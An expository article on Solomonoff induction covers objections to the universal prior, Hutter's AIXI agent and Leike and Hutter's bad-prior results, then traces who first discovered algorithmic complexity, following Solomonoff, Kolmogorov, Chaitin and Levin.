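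The theorem assumes that the source is computable. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, discusses a guarantee that drops this assumption and compares M with other predictors. A predictor's loss on each digit is −log₂ q, where q is the probability it gave to the digit that occurred. By dominance, M's total loss on every sequence exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most that predictor's complexity in bits.

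### Three objections to the prior

The most obvious objection to M is that nobody can compute it. Sterkenburg presents a version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which shows that every computable method must lack M's generality. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by calculating the predictor's forecast at each step and choosing a digit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. A method that learns every computable pattern must therefore be incomputable. This answer to the objection weakens the claim that M is the best available method, because Sterkenburg compared M with computable predictors on the grounds that people can use only those, and M is not one of them.

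A program can approximate M(x) from below, but its estimate of the forecast M(xy)/M(x) may rise or fall as its estimates of M(xy) and M(x) both rise. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, recommended searching for hypotheses with as much total weight as possible in the time available. We cannot know whether the search has missed a hypothesis with more weight.

Another objection is that M is only a semimeasure. Some programs print x and then calculate forever without printing anything else, so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x). Solomonoff restored the missing probability by setting M′ of the empty string to 1 and then, for each x,

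M′(x1) = M′(x) · M(x1)/(M(x0) + M(x1)),

with the same rule for x0. If M gives 0.3 to a following 0 and 0.6 to a following 1, the normalized forecasts are 1/3 and 2/3. Solomonoff argued that M′ can converge much faster than M. But a program can no longer approximate M′ from below, and around 1992 Solovay proved that any normalization must change the relative probabilities of some continuations by more than any constant factor. In 2008 Solomonoff answered that, when the source is computable, the expected effect of these changes on his own normalization quickly falls to zero.

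The choice of universal machine is harder to dismiss. If translating between two machines takes 100 bits, a hypothesis can have 2^100 (about 10^30) times as much weight on one as on the other. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a factor of up to 4^100 when the weights are first rescaled to add up to 1, because the rescaling can also differ by a factor of 2^100. By the convergence theorem, however, 100 extra bits of complexity add at most 35 to the total expected squared error. That is little over a long run, but a bound of 35 is useless to someone predicting only 20 digits.

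Several researchers have tried to remove the choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an attempt by Markus Müller to rate each machine by how briefly the others can simulate it. The process was supposed to settle on a stable set of ratings, but no such set exists. Averaging over machines doesn't remove the choice either. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proved that a mixture of the priors of all universal machines, with any suitable positive weights, is itself the prior of some universal machine, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine.

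Solomonoff regarded the freedom as useful because a researcher can build prior knowledge into the machine by giving short codes to concepts that are likely to help. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes instead that everyone agree on a minimal machine and account for prior knowledge separately. This makes the knowledge visible, though people must still agree on the machine. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* gives a result that holds on any universal machine. For every statistical model that meets certain computability conditions, Troiani and Murfet construct one fixed program that draws parameters at random and then generates data from them. The program's probability for any data set is within a factor of about 5.2 of the probability a Bayesian statistician would calculate from the model. M therefore falls short of the statistician's probability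 by at most a constant factor, which depends on the machine and the model but not on the amount of data. In a well-behaved model with ten parameters and a million observations, the usual penalty for fitting the parameters is about 100 bits, whichever machine is used.

### From prediction to action

Solomonoff's predictor has no influence on what it observes. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the theory to an agent, AIXI, that acts on its environment. In each cycle t the agent takes an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. If the agent operates for m cycles and values all rewards equally, it chooses

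a_t = arg max_(a_t) Σ_(e_t) max_(a_(t+1)) Σ_(e_(t+1)) … max_(a_m) Σ_(e_m) [r_t + … + r_m] · ξ(e_1…e_m ‖ a_1…a_m),

where

ξ(e_1…e_m ‖ a_1…a_m) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(e_1…e_m ‖ a_1…a_m).

The double bar separates percepts from the actions that lead to them, and ν now ranges over environments. Each ν gives the probabilities of percepts for any series of actions, and a percept can't depend on later actions. The square brackets contain the future rewards. Each sum averages over what the agent might observe, and each max selects the best action given what the agent has observed by then. The first operation, arg max, returns the action, not its value. Past percepts and actions stay fixed, so environments that gave those percepts low probability contribute little.

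The sum over environments has to come last because the agent must choose its later actions without knowing which environment it is in. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) puts this sum before the later maximizations. Taken literally, that order would let the agent choose its later actions as if it had learned the true environment after its first action.

A small example shows why AIXI sometimes explores. Button A always gives a reward of 0.5. Button B gives either 1 every time, with probability 0.3, or 0 every time. With two cycles left, pressing B first has an expected total reward of 0.3 + 0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 0.5 = 0.95, less than the 1.0 from pressing A twice. With three cycles left, pressing B first yields an expected 0.3 + 2 · 0.65 = 1.6, while pressing A every time yields only 1.5, so the agent tries B and switches to A if B gives no reward.

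*From AGI to ASI* (2026) states AIXI's optimality result, which is that AIXI maximizes expected total reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Like M, AIXI is incomputable. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes two interpretations of a semimeasure's missing probability. It may be the chance that the sequence of percepts ends, which Leike and Hutter compare to the agent's death, or it may reflect a defect in the predictor, so that the agent knows only a range of possible probabilities for what comes next. An agent's designer has to choose between these interpretations because the same action can have different values under each.

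### Bad priors for an agent

A poor choice of machine can harm an agent far more than a predictor, because an agent's actions determine which data it sees. Leike and Hutter prove this with what they call a dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy π, for instance one that always presses button A. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, and pays 0 forever after the first departure. Then form the new prior

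ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

This is still a universal prior, since it gives some weight to every environment. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so no observation can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains about 99% sure that disobedience means zero reward forever. Departing from π therefore yields less than 0.01 on average, so AIXI obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obedience.

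The distortion requires only a short translator. Leike and Hutter estimate that the altered machine can run the original one with ⌈−log₂ ε⌉ extra bits, which is 7 for ε = 0.01. In pure prediction, 7 bits would add at most 2.4 to the total squared error, but they can make AIXI obey an arbitrary rule permanently. Leike and Hutter mention a policy that guesses only every third digit correctly. AIXI does the same under the matching dogmatic prior, although random guessing would get half the digits right. The threat has little effect if the agent cares only about its next reward, in which case AIXI does succeed at prediction.

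They also construct a prior under which every action looks equally good throughout a finite lifetime of m cycles. The prior's machine scrambles the agent's m actions with m random bits from the program, so the predicted percepts don't depend on the actions. That machine has no program of m bits or fewer, which makes it look unnatural. One could require the machine to have short translators to and from a reference machine, but then the choice of reference machine needs to be justified.

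These results undermine the standard claims for AIXI's optimality. Shane Legg and Hutter based a measure of intelligence on the same weighted average, but it ranks AIXI highest only if the measure and the agent use the same machine. If the machines differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter also show that every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from other policies.

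*Realism about the external world* (2026) holds that only predictions true for every universal machine should count. Some results about agents meet this standard. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies the universal prior to whole universes that contain both the agent and its environment, and proves that the two are related under this prior, whichever machine is used. AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but may never learn what rewards other actions would have brought.

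Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds deliberate exploration to a Bayesian agent of this kind. Its average shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero in every computable environment, whichever machine defines the prior. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard of success. An agent can meet it by entering a trap, where little reward is available and the best policy is simple. BayesExp must also keep taking exploratory actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose a lot of reward.

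## Who discovered what first

Solomonoff was first with program-size complexity, and Levin was first with the version that uses self-delimiting programs. In both cases, though, someone else published the first full proofs.

### From the Zator report to the *Journal of the ACM*

In 1960 Solomonoff worked for the Zator Company, a small research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, funded mainly by the military. In *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026), his widow, Grace Solomonoff, dates the first version of his report to February 1960 and the revision to November. According to Gács and Vitányi, the report went to every Air Force contractor even vaguely interested in the subject. In April 1961 Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence and a close friend of Solomonoff, prominently mentioned its findings, including the invariance theorem, in a symposium paper. Solomonoff's two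 long articles followed in March and June 1964.

Kolmogorov came to the same measure a few years later. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, trace his progress through the titles of his talks at the Moscow Mathematical Society. In April 1961 he asked "What is information?", in October 1962 he discussed tables of random numbers, and on 24 April 1963 he presented a complexity measure for finite binary strings. In an article he submitted to the Indian journal *Sankhyā* around the same time, he called a finite sequence random if simple rules for selecting some of its terms hardly change the frequency of ones. He did not yet equate randomness with high complexity, but he promised a further article on measuring the complexity of the selection rules. He certainly had the definition by the autumn of 1964, when Martin-Löf heard of it from a colleague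 in Moscow, Leonid Bassalygo. Kolmogorov published it in early 1965. Gács and Vitányi say he lectured on description complexity from about 1961, but the titles suggest a later date, and he gave 1963–1964.

The *Journal of the ACM* received Chaitin's manuscript in October 1965 and a revised version in March 1966. It published the paper in October 1966, according to MIT CSAIL's *Journal of the ACM Bibliography*. In a footnote, Chaitin says he has "subsequently learned" of Kolmogorov's paper, which contains essentially the same definition of randomness. In another, he mentions a January 1966 research report in which Martin-Löf established statistical properties of sequences that are patternless on Kolmogorov's type of machine. Chaitin must have added at least this second footnote after submitting the paper, probably in the March revision. He does not mention Solomonoff.

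Kolmogorov's paper had been in print for some months when Chaitin submitted his, so the dates alone don't prove that Chaitin worked independently. The papers' contents are better evidence. Kolmogorov measured programs in bits, while Chaitin counted the states of a Turing machine and spent many pages redesigning it, which he would have had little reason to do if he had seen Kolmogorov's simpler definition. Li and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov complexity and its applications* (1989), also quote a later statement by Chaitin that he and Kolmogorov had proposed the definition independently, both unaware of Solomonoff's 1960 work.

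Chaitin's claim for 1966 is limited because, as Li and Vitányi point out, the machine-independent definition appears only in the sequel to that year's paper. They write that he arrived at it "apparently independently". He submitted the sequel in November 1965, but it did not appear until January 1969, almost four years after Kolmogorov's paper. The submission date alone does not show that the first manuscript contained the definition in bits.

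### Kolmogorov's acknowledgement

Kolmogorov learned of Solomonoff's articles only after publishing his own. In a 1968 paper based on a lecture he gave in San Remo in September 1967, he wrote that, as far as he knew, Solomonoff had been the first to publish the idea, and that he himself had reached similar conclusions in 1963–1964, before he knew of that work. Elsewhere he described the discovery as independent and simultaneous. This is fair if his work is compared with Solomonoff's 1964 articles, but Solomonoff's 1960 report came at least three years before Kolmogorov said he reached his conclusions.

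Solomonoff's publications received little attention until Kolmogorov began to cite them. Bienvenu and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of rigour, which Solomonoff admitted. They find that one can extract a proof of invariance from his 1964 article, but he does not state clearly what he is proving and only outlines "the heuristic reasoning". He writes that if one of his equations turns out to be meaningless or inconsistent, it should be modified in a way that keeps his later methods valid. When Kolmogorov told Levin to read and cite Solomonoff, Levin found the articles so frustrating that he soon gave up, although he later came to appreciate their ideas. Bienvenu and colleagues therefore credit Kolmogorov with the first precise published definition and the first published proof that universal description methods exist.

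### Whose complexity?

Gács and Vitányi call Solomonoff the first inventor of the theory and ask whether the term should be "Solomonoff complexity". They keep "Kolmogorov complexity" because the name is well established and everyone understands it. Li and Vitányi had thought a case could be made for "Solomonoff-Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity" but kept the usual name for the same reason.

Custom has kept the name "Kolmogorov complexity" in use, but a better argument for it is that the shortest program was not Solomonoff's main concern. Vitányi, in *Ray Solomonoff, Founding Father of Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes complexity as a side product of Solomonoff's universal prior. The textbook by Li and Vitányi, which Grace Solomonoff quotes, accordingly attaches Solomonoff's name to the universal distribution and Kolmogorov's to complexity. This division reflects what each man cared about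 most, but it leaves out Chaitin. In the 1975 paper, Chaitin chose impersonal names, calling the measure "program-size complexity" and proposing "algorithmic information theory" for the field, which now goes by that name.

### What each of them wanted

Solomonoff wanted a general method of prediction. By the age of sixteen he was looking for a technique that would solve all problems. At university he read Shannon and began to think about how few bits could store a given body of data, which he called the information packing problem. He hoped to derive probabilities from the answer, but a suitably chosen code can pack any string into a single bit. The invariance theorem removed this obstacle for long strings.

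Kolmogorov wanted to repair the foundations of probability theory and information theory. He had given probability its standard axioms in 1933, but he thought that applying them to real events required some form of von Mises's idea of frequency. However, he objected that limits in infinite sequences don't apply to the finite number of trials that anyone can observe. For a long time he believed that no exact theory of finite random sequences was possible. He changed his mind when he saw that there are few simple selection rules, which led him to measure complexity. He also wanted a theory of information that applied to individual objects. In his 1965 paper he concentrated on information and proposed only in a single sentence at the end that the most complex objects are random, whereas Chaitin devoted the third part of his first paper to randomness.

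In a 2021 interview, excerpted in Mind Matters' *How did Ray Solomonoff Kickstart Algorithmic Information Theory?*, Chaitin said that Solomonoff was interested in prediction and artificial intelligence, while he himself preferred to ask whether a given string of bits has any structure. He was fascinated that most strings have none, but that this can almost never be proved of a particular string. The difference between their interests was less clear in 1966. Chaitin's first paper discusses a scientist who looks for a law in a series of observations, which is close to Solomonoff's problem, and Chaitin did not notice the limits on proof until 1970.

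In the interview Chaitin also said that he had written his forgotten school essay on randomness for admission to a Columbia University programme for gifted high-school students. A footnote by von Neumann later reminded him of it. As Chaitin remembered it, von Neumann asked in the footnote whether the theory of games requires a world that contains randomness, such as quantum mechanics describes. Chaitin thought that a sequence without structure would do just as well. After he began to work out the mathematics, the dean of City College excused him from classes because of the length of the paper he was writing.

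Bienvenu and colleagues, relying on recollections Chaitin published in 2007, connect the essay with his entry to the Bronx High School of Science in 1962. If that date is right, he had the idea of randomness as incompressibility before Kolmogorov's talk of April 1963, though after Solomonoff's report. But both accounts date from more than forty years later, and they differ about the occasion. The earliest firm date for Chaitin's work is still October 1965.

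Chaitin also told a story that is generous to Solomonoff. At a panel discussion in New York, he said, Minsky surprised him by declaring that the decisive step forward since Gödel was to use this approach to make predictions. Minsky admitted that finding the best prediction would take an infinite amount of computing, but he suspected that good approximations existed and thought everybody should look for them. Chaitin remarked that Minsky liked to be provocative. The story fits what Minsky wrote in 2010, in a passage that Grace Solomonoff quotes. He recalled that he completely abandoned his own early theories of how neural networks might learn once Solomonoff had shown him his ideas on inductive inference.

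### Self-delimiting programs in Moscow and New York

In a 1970 survey, Levin and his fellow student Alexander Zvonkin introduced the universal semimeasure, the modern form of the universal prior M. According to Gács and Vitányi, Levin needed a natural setting for studying complexity and randomness and was not responding to Solomonoff. But Solomonoff had already used machines of the same kind in 1964. In a footnote, Levin and Zvonkin suggested considering the probability that an output begins with n zeros followed by a 1. This probability gives n a weight, whose negative logarithm is the prefix complexity of n, up to a constant.

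Levin used this definition in a thesis he tried to defend in Novosibirsk in 1971. All the reviews were positive, but the jury rejected the thesis and mentioned his "unclear political position" in its report, which effectively barred him from defending any thesis in the Soviet Union. He thought Soviet journals might soon refuse his work too, so between 1973 and 1977 he rushed to publish a number of short, cryptic articles, many without proofs. Peter Gács, a Hungarian mathematician who had worked with Levin in Moscow during the 1972–73 academic year, published some of Levin's results in an article of his own and credited him with the idea of prefix complexity.

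All three of the earliest papers on prefix complexity state that its two definitions, by program length and by algorithmic probability, agree up to a constant. The dates come from Bienvenu and colleagues and from Chaitin's paper:

| Author | Submitted or received | Published | Agreement of the two definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin | 9 January 1974 | 1974 in Russian, 1976 in English | Stated without proof |
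| Gács | 9 April 1974 | 1974 in Russian, 1975 in English | Stated without proof |
| Chaitin | April 1974 | July 1975 | Proved |

So Levin has priority for the definition, and Chaitin published the first proof that its two forms agree. Chaitin can hardly have taken the idea from Levin's article, which went to the printer in August 1974, four months after the *Journal of the ACM* received his own. He also had his own route to the idea. In the 2021 interview, he recalled opening a 1970 paper with Shannon's diagram of a communication channel, with the smallest program as the message. That picture leads naturally to the question of how the receiver knows where a program ends. Chaitin presented the finished theory at a conference at Notre Dame, Indiana, in October 1974.

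Chaitin's machine differs from Levin's in how it treats extensions of a program that produces x. Levin requires every extension to produce x too, while Chaitin requires every extension to produce nothing. The resulting complexities differ by at most a constant.

Several people share credit for the chain rule, which splits the complexity of a pair into two parts. Early in his undergraduate years, Levin found a version for plain complexity, with a logarithmic error, and hoped it would persuade Kolmogorov to supervise him. When they spoke in August 1967, Kolmogorov said he had just discovered the same result. Levin and Chaitin later independently reduced the error to a constant by using prefix complexity. The first proofs of this result are in Gács's 1974 article and Chaitin's 1975 article.

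Chaitin himself named another forerunner, David Willis, whose *Computational complexity and probability constructions* appeared in the *Journal of the ACM* in April 1970. In his 1975 paper, Chaitin recommended the article and wrote that it was clear "in retrospect" that Willis was aware of some of the basic ideas, though he took them in a different direction. Chaitin already knew the article by July 1974, when he published a paper that cites it, according to MIT CSAIL's bibliography.

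As a referee of the 1975 paper, the German mathematician Claus-Peter Schnorr told Chaitin that its definition of random sequences agreed with Martin-Löf's. Chaitin credited him with the result. In a 2006 talk, Schnorr recalled sending Chaitin comments and suggestions, and said that the paper had made Chaitin "one of the basic investigators of complexity".

Schnorr had already proved a similar theorem in May 1972 for a different measure, which he called process complexity. It uses monotone machines, and a sequence is random exactly when the process complexity of its first n digits stays within a constant of n. Levin had described much the same criterion to Kolmogorov in a letter between August 1970 and January 1971, but he did not publish it until 1973, so a researcher in the West was again the first to print the result.

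### Disagreements about credit

In a short historical note written around 1980, in *A Concept of Independence with Applications in Various Fields of Mathematics*, Levin traces the theory to Kolmogorov and Solomonoff and lists Chaitin's 1966 paper only under "see also". He adds that Chaitin "rediscovered independently" a number of results by Kolmogorov, Gács and Levin himself, in what he calls Chaitin's famous work of 1975. Bienvenu and colleagues reach nearly the same conclusion, that Levin introduced prefix complexity and Chaitin rediscovered and popularized it.

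The sharpest criticism comes from Li and Vitányi, who warn that readers with an interest in history "get short shrift" in Chaitin's 1987 book. They write that it refers to no publications on Kolmogorov complexity except his own and does not even mention Kolmogorov or Solomonoff. They do not suggest that Chaitin took his results from others. In his 1975 paper, however, Chaitin had named Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and himself as the first workers in the field. Grace Solomonoff mentions Chaitin in a single neutral sentence, saying that he developed a version of the complexity measure later in the 1960s.

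The known dispute between Gács and Chaitin is philosophical. Urquhart (2001), in *Interesting review of Chaitin*, describes a review of Chaitin's work that Gács published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 1989. Chaitin held that his theorems support an empirical style of mathematics, in which mathematicians adopt new axioms because they prove useful, much as physicists adopt laws. Gács argued against this using Levin's theorem on the conservation of information. According to the theorem, neither computation nor coin tossing can be expected to increase the information that one object contains about another by more than a constant. Levin compared trying to do so to torturing a witness who knows nothing about the crime. Bienvenu and colleagues also refer to Gács's review when they credit Levin with prefix complexity, but neither they nor the participants describe an open quarrel with Chaitin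 over who came first.
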